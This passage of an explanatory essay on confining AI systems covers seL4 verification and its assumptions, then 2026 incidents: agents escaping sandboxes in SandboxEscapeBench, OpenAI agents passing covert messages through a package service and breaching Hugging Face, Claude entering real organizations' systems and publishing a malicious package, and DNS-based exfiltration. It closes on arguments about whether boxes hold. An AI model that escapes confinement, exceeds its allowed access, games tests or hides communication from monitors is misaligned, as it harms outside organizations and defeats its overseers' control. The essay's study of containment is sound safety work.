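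### The seL4 proofs

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, developed by researchers in Sydney. It is a microkernel, so the verified code is only about 10,000 lines. A program can use an object only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is a token the kernel keeps that specifies the object and what the holder may do with it.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a chain of proofs. The first shows that the security properties follow from an abstract specification of what each system call does. The next, of functional correctness, shows that the kernel's C code behaves only as the specification allows. On some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

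The two main security theorems are integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without authorization, and confidentiality, which means that it cannot learn information without authorization. Together they rule out escapes and leaks, to the extent that the model accurately describes the machine.

Confidentiality is hard to preserve between a specification and the code that implements it. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* warns that security properties tend to get lost when developers turn a design into code step by step. Suppose a specification allows a system call to return either 0 or 1. Code that always returns the value of a secret bit would satisfy the specification but leak the secret. The seL4 team therefore used a specification that leaves no such choice open.

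Strict noninterference would also stop the tax program from giving its results to anyone. NICTA (2013), the research organization then behind seL4, proved a version called intransitive noninterference. Under this version, the firm could let information flow from the tax program to a printer only through a checking program. The theorem guarantees that information cannot bypass the checker, but not that the checker will detect salaries hidden in the results.

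Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that take fixed turns on the processor. A program cannot signal by giving up its turn early, because the next group still has to wait. As with Lipner's proposals, this leaves the processor idle at times.

### Effort and coverage

The team completed the functional correctness proof on 29 July 2009. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, summarizes the original paper's figures as about 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years of work specific to seL4. Each line of C therefore took about 23 lines of proof. According to Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, the proofs had grown to more than a million lines by 2022 as the team extended them to more properties and processors.

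The proofs still do not cover every version of the kernel. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with announcements from the summer of 2026.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Not listed |
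| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Trustworthy Systems |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes, since June 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit PC processors | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The RISC-V machine-code entry comes from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the research group's own summary. The Foundation's list does not include it.

Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification, produced the 64-bit Arm result. Getting from functional correctness to confidentiality on this processor family took more than two years. According to Barry (2026), part of the difficulty was that the contents of virtual processors and floating-point units can stay in physical registers after the kernel switches programs.

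Much AI-written code runs on PC servers with many cores. For these servers, seL4 has a proof of functional correctness that covers only a single core without virtual machines, and it has no completed security theorem. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the company Neutrality is building a cloud platform on seL4 and intends it to close this gap.

### What the proofs assume

Most of the assumptions below come from the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The right-hand column gives a failure that could occur even if every proof were correct.

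| Assumption | Failure that would get past the proof |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code, and the code that manages caches, are correct | A mistake when the kernel switches programs lets one alter another's register |
| The processor works as modelled | The processor applies a page table's rules too late, as in Meltdown |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a correct starting state | A program starts with access to memory it should not have |
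| The operator configures the system correctly | The tax program receives write access to the program that checks it |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel (confidentiality only) | A program signals through the timing of a shared cache |
| The proof assistant and its logic are sound | The assistant accepts a false proof |

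Of these risks, configuration errors are easier to reduce than wrong assumptions about hardware. On some processors, a verified program can set up the system from a written description, which removes many configuration errors. But Meier and Liu (2024), in *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, argue that seL4's hardware assumptions do not match reality, because a modern chip is a collection of processors running untrustworthy firmware. The graphics processors that run AI models also read and write memory directly, so the proof would also depend on assumptions about their behaviour.

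Programmers may also misunderstand what the team has proved. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) points out that nobody has yet shown that the formal specification matches the reference manual's description of the system calls. A programmer who relies on the manual could build an insecure system on a correct kernel.

The record so far fits this division between proof and assumption. According to the seL4 Foundation, the verified code has had no functional correctness defects since 2009. Heiser (2026) quotes a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would mean 10 to 30 in a kernel of that size. The Foundation is judging its own product, but it also cites outside tests of CompCert, a verified compiler. Researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for cases where compilers produced wrong code, and CompCert's development version was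 the only one in which they found none.

The unproved parts have had many defects. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced three serious ones in July. On 32-bit Arm, a missing check before a cache operation let a program with enough capabilities crash the whole system. Another flaw let a program overwrite one of another program's registers. Both affected verified configurations, because the proofs had assumed that the code involved was correct. The third flaw was in the unverified support for virtual machines on PC processors, and it let a malicious guest, together with the program managing it, run its own code in the kernel. The next release fixed further problems outside the proofs, some of which Anthropic had reported.

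Attackers can also use the list of assumptions to decide where to look for weaknesses. But the list is much shorter than the code of a conventional kernel, so defenders know where to concentrate their testing.

### DARPA's helicopter trials

The US military research agency DARPA tested seL4 against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The largest test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that in 2013 a red team of professional penetration testers broke into the helicopter's original software and could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere.

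Fisher describes the redesign in *Formal Methods at Scale*. One computer controlled the flight using C code. The researchers generated both this code and a list of properties to prove from specialized languages. A second computer communicated with the ground station and directed the first. It ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for the camera software, which ran on Linux.

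The red team could install its own code in the camera partition, so it started as an attacker who had already compromised Linux. Kevin Hartnett's 2016 *Quanta Magazine* article on the trials reports that the team had six weeks and more access than a real attacker could expect, but failed to take over the helicopter. DARPA later repeated the attack during a flight with two test pilots on board, and the helicopter survived it.

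This is good evidence that isolation can stop skilled people who already control a neighbouring program. But the redesign changed much more than the kernel, so the trials cannot show how much of the improvement was due to seL4. The attackers were also trying to take control, which tests integrity more than confidentiality, so a camera partition that leaked a few bits through the cache would have passed.

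Isolation also does not make permitted messages safe. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks (2025)* discusses security flaws in MAVLink, a messaging protocol for drones, and presents an attack model that threatens the HACMS approach.

### Time protection

The confidentiality theorem leaves out timing channels, so the seL4 researchers have been trying to extend it to cover them. In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Yarom and colleagues argued that an operating system should prevent programs from affecting one another's timing, just as it prevents them from accessing one another's memory. They built this protection into an experimental version of seL4.

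The kernel must handle every part of the processor that one program can leave changed for the next. It divides the large caches outside the core by giving each program memory that maps to a different part of the cache.

The kernel cannot divide the small caches and predictors inside the core this way, so it flushes them when it switches programs. The duration of the flush can leak information, because flushing may take longer if the last program changed a lot of data. The kernel therefore waits until the longest possible switching time has passed before it starts the next program.

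The method was effective where the hardware allowed it, but the PC and Arm processors that Ge tested had no instruction for flushing some of their internal state. Software can try to clear a cache by filling it with other data. But to prove that this works, the researchers would need to know exactly how the cache chooses what to discard, and manufacturers are unlikely to publish that.

The researchers instead want a contract in which the manufacturer guarantees certain instructions that the proof can rely on. *Can We Prove Time Protection? (2019)* claimed that a proof would be possible for hardware that meets such a contract. A research processor called Cheshire, built with ETH Zurich, now has the main missing features, including an instruction, absent from ordinary servers, that flushes the core's internal state and waits for a fixed time.

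The proof of time protection for seL4 is unfinished. Researchers published a formal definition of time protection for operating systems in 2023, and *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels (2023)* describes how to build on the existing confidentiality proofs. In June 2026, Sison, in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, still presented the proof as work in progress. The plan is to prove the property for the abstract specification and then extend the proof to the C code, starting with programs that may not communicate at all.

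One-way communication is harder. Suppose the firm's server can write tax rates to a page of shared memory that the tax program can only read. Reading the page changes what is in the cache, so the server's next access may be faster or slower, and the tax program can use the timing to send a message back. A 2025 thesis by Varun Sethu tested three remedies on existing hardware. Copying the data between separate pages was slow, reserving part of the cache wasted space, and filling the cache with other data still let information leak. The team is now trying a cache on Cheshire that the kernel can flush one part at a time.

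Even a finished proof would apply only to programs that take turns, because programs running at the same time on different cores still share the path to memory. An operator could avoid this problem by letting only one group of programs use the machine at a time, but this would leave cores idle.

### Could proofs make AI safe?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to extend proof well beyond the kernel. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argue that proof is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI. People would write formal requirements, and AI would design systems that meet them and find the proofs. Secure hardware would run only programs that came with a valid proof.

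Tegmark and Omohundro's argument relies on the fact that a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. A short, simple program can verify a proof from an untrusted source, including a hostile AI. No AI, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible, so a correct proof would hold against a superintelligence as well as against a human attacker. They hope that AI can help extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that people can verify, since they do not expect to prove much about the network directly.

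Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. To prove that an AI will not help cause a pandemic, for example, somebody would need a formal model of the relevant biology, and no such model exists. Even with a good model, measuring the starting conditions precisely enough would be unrealistic. Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would improve the models much before it was too late.

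One reply is that safety engineers rarely need a complete model. They can choose simple designs and leave wide margins, just as bridge builders do instead of modeling every atom of steel. The approach suits isolation because people design both the kernel and the processor, and seL4 shows that they can prove useful properties of at least the kernel.

But Dickson's objection applies to seL4 too, on a smaller scale. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel, and the seL4 Foundation writes, "We know this not to be the case." An AI box also has a person at the end of its permitted channel, and nobody has formally defined an answer that will not manipulate its reader. A superior adversary cannot defeat a theorem, as Tegmark and Omohundro rightly say, but it could look for differences between the real system and the one in the theorem. Proof is therefore much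 more promising for the isolation mechanism than for the AI's effect on the world.

### AI-written proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make proofs easier to produce, and they already seem to be right. In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues reported in *AlphaProof Code* that AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved security properties of the code that implements Signal's encrypted messaging. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, down to the level of machine code. The work took four weeks, according to a Punjabi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026), whereas expert teams usually need years. When the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, the system proved that the altered versions were insecure.

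The number of lines is a poor measure of progress, since an AI may write a much longer proof than a person would. Signal's code is also not a kernel, so it does not have to keep hostile programs apart while they run. The evidence for seL4 itself is more limited. *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4*, a ranking of proof tools on the website Wizwand, lists a success rate of 77.6% for a system from March 2026, compared with 40.3% for an established tool that does not use a language model. The seL4 Foundation still described verification in 2026 as slower than writing the software.

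The work left for people is mostly deciding what to prove. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor descriptions, more than twice the length of seL4's verified code. An error in them could make a correct proof worthless, and AI agents cannot determine whether a specification describes what people want.

The proof checker is also part of the trusted computing base, and it too has had flaws. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including the checker of Lean, the proof assistant that DeepMind used. These flaws are especially dangerous when an untrusted AI writes the proof, because it could look for a false proof that the checker accepts.

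Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. The developers then had AI translate this checker into another programming language, so that a bug in one compiler would be unlikely to affect both versions. The people confining an AI could require every checker to accept a proof before they relied on it, though they would still have to read the specification themselves.

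## AI systems as the confined program

An AI agent that can find mistakes in a proof checker can also look for mistakes in its own sandbox. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can run a command, read the result and decide what to run next, until something works or its budget runs out. In 2026, researchers measured how often agents could escape when told to. AI companies also discovered that some of their agents had reached the internet during tests meant to keep them offline.

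### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) created SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 practice escapes. Each task puts an agent in a container that has a planted weakness and runs inside a virtual machine. A file on the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a secret string. An agent that submits this string has escaped the container, but it is still inside the virtual machine and can do no harm elsewhere.

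The researchers tell the agent that it is in a container and must escape, but not which weakness they planted. In most tasks the agent starts as the container's root user. Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. The experts' difficulty ratings ranged from 1 to 5.

The best models usually succeeded at levels 1 and 2, which include mistakes such as running a container in privileged mode. At level 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model succeeded at level 4 or 5. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest tasks would take an experienced specialist one to two hours. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them.

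The researchers had to update the paper within months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved all 18 tasks at least once. It failed in 14 attempts, so its success rate was 84% if it made the full 90. In all 14, the sandbox had stopped responding, which the researchers attribute to the agent's own attacks. They count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's run.

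Part of this improvement may come from a larger token budget. The newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the older ones. In the first round of tests, success had risen steadily with each doubling of the budget, so GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 might also have done better with more tokens.

The paper gives two overall success rates for Opus 4.5, 49% and 56%. The first is the share of attempts that succeeded. The second may be the share of tasks the model solved at least once, since ten out of 18 tasks is 56% and the paper uses that measure for Mythos Preview in the same passage.

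A capable model can still get a low score. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of attempts, while the older GPT-5 succeeded in 50%. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped working on the task before using up its budget, and it often asked whether it had authorization. A keeper who trusted its score would be depending partly on the model's reluctance, which different instructions or further training might remove.

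The benchmark also leaves out much of what would matter in an AI box. Every task uses a known type of flaw with a known exploit. Nobody monitored the agents while they worked, and they had no reason to be stealthy. The benchmark excludes hypervisor escapes, hardware side channels and attempts to persuade the operators. Mythos Preview's result is therefore strong evidence that a badly configured or outdated container will not hold such a model, but it does not measure how the model would do against an up-to-date virtual machine.

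The researchers' own mistakes may be more worrying. While they were developing the benchmark, agents found four unintended routes to the secret text, including default login details that the researchers had left on the virtual machine. The researchers were specialists building a test of escapes, yet the agents found these gaps before they did.

Anthropic had already seen an escape outside the benchmark, during a safety test in which it told Mythos Preview to try to break out of a restricted environment. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the model developed a "moderately sophisticated" exploit, reached the internet and published details of what it had done. The researcher in charge found out from an unexpected message from the model.

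### Flaws that AI found in hypervisors

Other researchers have asked AI to look for flaws in the software that runs virtual machines. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the model found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, a host program like QEMU or Firecracker. Companies were using the monitor, which was written in a memory-safe language. As with Firecracker's 2019 flaw, the error was in code that bypasses the language's checks. It let a malicious guest write to parts of the host process's memory that should have been out of its reach.

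The model needed no human help after the initial request to find a flaw. Carlini and colleagues say that a guest could easily use the flaw to disrupt the host, but the model failed to produce a working escape. They did not name the product because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw. Outsiders therefore could not check the claim at the time, but Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of its evidence to let them check it later.

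Mythos Preview failed here to turn a flaw into a working exploit, but models have improved quickly at this step. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In another case, it combined four flaws in a web browser to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's.

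*MAD Bugs*, by the security company Calif, describes a working escape from QEMU for which Claude wrote about 1,500 lines of code. When run by an ordinary program in a guest, the code opened the calculator on the host, whereas many earlier escapes had needed administrative rights in the guest. The code exploited a flaw in QEMU's emulated graphics card, which could miscalculate how much memory a picture needed. A separate library had caught such errors until a 2023 change to QEMU bypassed its check.

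Calif's staff chose the target, suggested comparing an old version of QEMU with the latest one, and asked for an escape. Their instructions totaled about a dozen short messages. They say they never pointed Claude to the solution when it got stuck. If Calif's account is right, the AI contributed more here than in most earlier work.

But somebody else had already reported the flaw, and QEMU's developers had fixed it in version 11.0.0 in April 2026, though not in older versions. Calif can't tell whether Claude found the flaw independently or worked backwards from the published fix. Either would be a problem for anyone trying to confine an AI. If Claude worked backwards, an agent can use a public fix to attack any machine that hasn't installed it. The escape also required the guest to have access to a screen-sharing service on the host, which is common on servers but not the default in the Mac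 product that Calif attacked.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In the Calif and Anthropic experiments, people had asked for an exploit. The best-documented unrequested escape took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It used ExploitGym, a set of tests that require an agent to exploit software flaws.

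OpenAI ran the agents' commands in cloud sandboxes without direct internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy of the service, which fetched software from the internet and passed it on to the agents.

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to training runs in May. Some tasks were impossible because they depended on files that the agents could not access. Agents began to leave requests for these files in Artifactory, where other agents found the requests and replied. By 26 May, some agents had also found a flaw that let them use Artifactory to contact the internet.

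On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym tests used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. OpenAI discovered this only after the service stopped working on 4 July. It rebuilt the service, blocked the vulnerable parts and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Early the next day, agents were on the internet again, this time through another unknown flaw, according to the report.

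Some of the agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their tests. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

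Lampson's rules describe most of what went wrong. Letting the agents use Artifactory broke his transitivity rule, because the service was unconfined (it had to reach the internet) and too flawed to be trusted. Even a flawless sandbox around each agent would not have helped, because every agent could still use the same faulty service.

The exchange of notes was a storage channel in Lampson's sense. METR (2026), a research organization outside OpenAI that investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. The agents at first wrote ordinary files using credentials that OpenAI had given them all, which required no software flaw. After the rebuild, they put their messages in folder names instead, much as Saltzer's program could send a number by creating files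 for another program to count.

OpenAI's arrangement also broke the rule that a confined program should keep nothing between runs. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to make themselves administrators. The research model had also trained while the message board and the internet connection were available, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended tools. A complete reset of the machines would not have removed the resulting habits, because they were stored in the model's weights.

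The agents' goal was apparently only to do well in the tests. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the tests but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also took part more often when OpenAI gave them a larger budget for reasoning. The case resembles Babcock's thought experiment about *Super Mario Brothers*, in which an AI breaks out of its console just to raise its score.

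The agents' main route to the internet was through a weakness in a trusted service outside the sandbox, as Miner (2026) argues in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*. Miner's claim that "the sandbox walls held" is right about that route, but the agents also broke through other barriers. On 9 July, two agents independently gained root access to the virtual machine around their sandbox. On 19 July, others escaped from a container running Artifactory and took over the machine beneath it by adapting an existing exploit for a recently published flaw in the machine's kernel.

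### Tests that were open to the internet

Anthropic's agents reached the internet without having to break out of any isolation. After OpenAI's disclosure, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to Miner, it found that Claude had entered the production systems of three real organizations across six runs. The test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the tests with it, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected.

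In one incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Willison (2026) notes that a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware installed this one, which then sent the company's credentials back to Claude. Automated scanners had the package removed within about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is a poor estimate of how often Claude would misuse a connection, because many of the other runs may have given it no reason to look for one. The instructions also make Claude's behaviour harder to judge, since an agent that believes it is in a simulation may attack a real company without knowing it. They don't excuse all of the behaviour, because in one incident Claude eventually recognized that a system was real and carried on.

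Anthropic reports that each incident involved a single agent, which did not try to hide what it had done. The company later simulated one of the incidents and tested two newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions much less often than the original model, but still at rates that Anthropic calls "concerning".

OpenAI's next incident also resulted from an incomplete barrier. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes an agent that was working on an information-search task on 20 September and was not supposed to have internet access. The agent found that it could use a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the network addresses of websites, and it used these lookups to send questions to a public chatbot. Most networks need such a service, so it is easy to overlook as a way out. OpenAI said the incident had "exposed a gap" in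 its network restrictions and paused the training of its most advanced models.

A sandbox can also fail when a person or program outside it runs what the agent has written. In July, researchers at Pillar Security demonstrated this with four coding assistants: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Miner explains that in each case the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file, such as a settings file for the programmer's editor. A trusted program outside then followed the instructions in the file. Copying an AI's program out of an air-gapped room carries the same danger, but here software did the copying and running automatically. Cursor's developers have fixed the flaw in their product.

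The table sorts the cases by the route out.

| Case in 2026 | Route out | Isolation that the agents broke |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face, July | Unknown flaws in a package service that the agents were allowed to use | The sandbox inside a virtual machine, in at least two runs |
| OpenAI's own servers, 19 July | Published flaw in a kernel | A container |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Internet access that the testers had left on by mistake | None |
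| OpenAI's search task, 20 September | Address lookups that the network rules failed to block | None reported |
| Coding assistants, July (demonstrations) | Trusted programs that ran the agents' files | None |

### Boundaries that held

There appears to be no public report of an AI agent escaping its own confinement through a hypervisor flaw. OpenAI's report describes agents that gained control of a virtual machine from inside a container, but none that escaped from a virtual machine to its host. After the incident, OpenAI required every run in that research environment to use a small virtual machine.

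The attack on Hugging Face also tested another company's sandboxes. The agents took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, became root inside the customer's container, and used it as a base for the attack. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that the platform "was not compromised in any way". The customer had left an entry point open that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes.

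Ordinary network rules stopped some attempts as well. When one of the agents with root access to its virtual machine tried to contact the internet directly on 9 July, OpenAI's controls refused the connection, and the agent then went through Artifactory.

These successes are encouraging but limited. As with air gaps and USB drives, an easier route was available, so the harder ones got little testing. The agents were trying to reach the internet, and the container on Modal was already connected to it, so they may not have needed to break out. Modal was also assessing its own product, though OpenAI's report repeats its conclusion.

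### How quickly people responded

Through monitoring, OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted these early signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. The staff on duty traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and reach other parts of the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

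The response on 19 July was better but slow. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, just over five and a half hours later. In between, the agents escaped from the container and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI did not connect the activity with Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

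Later that month, AISI responded faster after an OpenAI model it was testing set up accounts and services on the real internet, outside the simulated network the model was meant to attack. OpenAI reports that AISI's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and that AISI staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

OpenAI now wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something serious. Staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company says that if this monitoring had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the June alert came two weeks before the breach, and people decided not to act on it, so the new rule about pausing is probably more important than getting warnings earlier.

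### Capable models or careless construction

Security specialists disagreed about how much of this to credit to the models. OpenAI's report calls the July incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. The agents found at least four previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, including one that provided a new way out after OpenAI had closed the old one. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who pointed out that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about the flaw that let the agents out.

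Others mainly blamed poor construction. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said such tests belong on machines "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Colin Shea-Blymyer, also of Georgetown, thought OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy". Sophos contrasted OpenAI's unknown flaw with Anthropic's case. It gave Anthropic credit for finding its incidents through its own audit, although the earliest had gone unnoticed since April.

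ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* suggested that the agents' notes might have been the software working as intended. OpenAI's technical report contradicts this. It describes the message board as unintended and explains how agents rebuilt it after losing the first one. But following the article's advice to check the configuration repeatedly would have prevented Anthropic's incidents.

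Poor construction explains more of the incidents in the table. Only the route to Hugging Face depended on previously unknown flaws, and even there OpenAI had made the agents' work easier. It gave them all the same credentials for a shared service, set them tasks that may have been impossible, and resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the service. A machine with preloaded software and no network connection would have blocked the routes to the internet in July, in September and in Anthropic's tests.

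Such a machine would be less convenient, which helps explain why the companies did not use one. An agent could install only the software its operators had thought to provide. Ji suggests that engineers might have to fly to a data centre and plug into the network there instead of running tests remotely. OpenAI had accepted the risk of a connected service because some tasks needed software, and it judged that risk by what it believed its models could do.

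The models' ability still matters because it determines how much damage a mistake causes. A forgotten connection is harmless if the confined program can do nothing with it, but Claude used one to enter three organizations. The agents' behaviour matters too. OpenAI later found that they attacked systems outside the test less than a hundredth as often when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product. That setup would make an incident less likely, but would not have closed any of the routes. OpenAI had announced a series of security improvements by 18 August. The agent that reached a chatbot a month later needed only an address lookup, which those improvements had failed to block.

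## Whether isolation could hold against a strategically superior adversary

None of the agents in the incidents of 2026 was a strategically superior adversary. OpenAI's agents left messages where staff noticed them, and Anthropic's made no attempt to hide what they had done. An adversary that planned over months and predicted its keepers' responses would have been more careful. Many writers on AI infer from the history of software isolation that no box could hold one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

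1. Complex isolation software has always contained exploitable flaws.
2. Human attackers found those flaws.
3. A strategically superior adversary would find more flaws than people do, and find them faster.
4. So a strategically superior adversary would get out of any box built from complex software.

Complex isolation software has had flaws wherever people have searched hard. The widely used hypervisors, container runtimes and browser sandboxes have all had escapes. The verified part of seL4 has a far better record, but it is very small, and a box for a large AI model usually also needs graphics processors and their drivers. Slides by Babcock and colleagues quote a former driver developer at the chip maker Nvidia, who estimated in 2015 that a graphics driver had one to two million lines of code, plus another million for each programming interface it supports. Operators can hardly do without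 the driver, but they can run any code the AI writes on a separate machine with no graphics processor, which keeps the driver out of that code's attack surface.

Human attackers did find the flaws, though under better conditions than a confined program would have. Yibelo developed the full PwnEscape attack on his own machines, where a crash alerted nobody. A confined AI has only the machine it is in, and its operators would notice a crash. But much isolation software is open source, so an AI that had learned the code in training could look for flaws by reasoning about it. With enough computing power, it could also test attacks on a copy of the software inside its own environment.

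There is now direct evidence that AI can find more flaws, and find them faster. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one Firefox release in April 2026 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's engineers had seen no type of flaw that people could find and the model could not. They had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, so the evidence doesn't yet show that AI can find kinds of flaws nobody has imagined.

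The step to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Finding many flaws in general does not show that an AI could find one in this particular box, reach it with the inputs available, and use it before anyone intervenes. The argument also understates the risk because it considers only escapes. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* lists things a boxed AI might say to its keeper without needing any software flaw. It might say that only it can prevent a catastrophe, or correctly predict a disaster and then say that it could have prevented it.

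### Missing successes and oversized code

Published escapes are a biased sample because nobody reports when a hypervisor works as intended. The large public clouds run enormous numbers of virtual machines, apparently without a publicly confirmed case of one customer using a hypervisor flaw to break into another's machine. Counting those successes would give a very low estimate of the chance of escape per virtual machine.

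That figure is of little use in judging whether a virtual machine could hold an AI, because almost none of those machines held a program that was trying to get out. The code behind Januscape was in KVM for 16 years. On any host that exposed it, every day without an escape would count as a success, even though a sufficiently skilled guest could have attacked the isolation. Trials in which capable attackers try and fail are much better evidence. The HACMS red team failed to take over a helicopter from inside one of its partitions, and the agents that gained root access to their virtual machines in July did not go on to reach the host. Both cases are some evidence that isolation can hold, but the red team was human and the agents had an easier way out.

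A second objection to the record is that most of the escapes exploited large bodies of unverified code, much of it unnecessary, so a simpler box might do much better. Babcock and colleagues take this view in their slides, writing that security flaws "aren't magic", so people can identify the types in advance and limit the consequences. They recommend fixing individual flaws in the short term and the architecture in the long term.

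This is a good reply to the view that all boxes are equally hopeless, because removing a component defeats every attack on it, however clever the attacker. It is less reassuring about the boxes people will build. The same slides predict that researchers will do all their AGI experiments on networked computers so that developers can get their work done, and the package service that OpenAI's agents exploited was there for the same reason. Trimming software also doesn't help with flaws in the processor, such as Meltdown.

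### What superior ability changes

Kernel designers already assume that the isolated program is malicious and will try whatever it can. Even a lucky amateur might exploit a reachable flaw, but no adversary can exploit code that has none. On this view, a superior adversary poses no new kind of problem, because it can find existing flaws more easily but can't add flaws to software it has no access to.

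The logic is right, which is why a proof that covers all inputs is so valuable. In practice, though, security has relied on flaws being expensive to find. Mozilla acknowledges that software makers had long regarded eliminating all exploits as unrealistic. They tried instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and those attackers would be reluctant to waste one. The price of a hypervisor escape deters most criminals. It would not deter an adversary that could find its own for the cost of some computing time, and the AI model that helped to find PwnEscape was already cheap to use. When finding flaws becomes that cheap, cost no longer protects the system, and the isolation has to work as well as its designers assumed.

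The reply also applies only to software mechanisms such as page tables, which treat every program alike. People respond differently to different speakers, so an adversary that can predict what will persuade its keeper has a way out that a weaker one lacks. A sender that can work out which single bit would do the most harm also has an advantage over a weaker one, as in Schroeder de Witt's strategic confinement problem.

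### A small chance, repeated

Suppose each attempt to escape has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n.$$

If a box stops 99.9% of escape attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 63%. An AI that works day and night, perhaps in many copies, could make 1,000 attempts quickly, so the box seems certain to fail before long.

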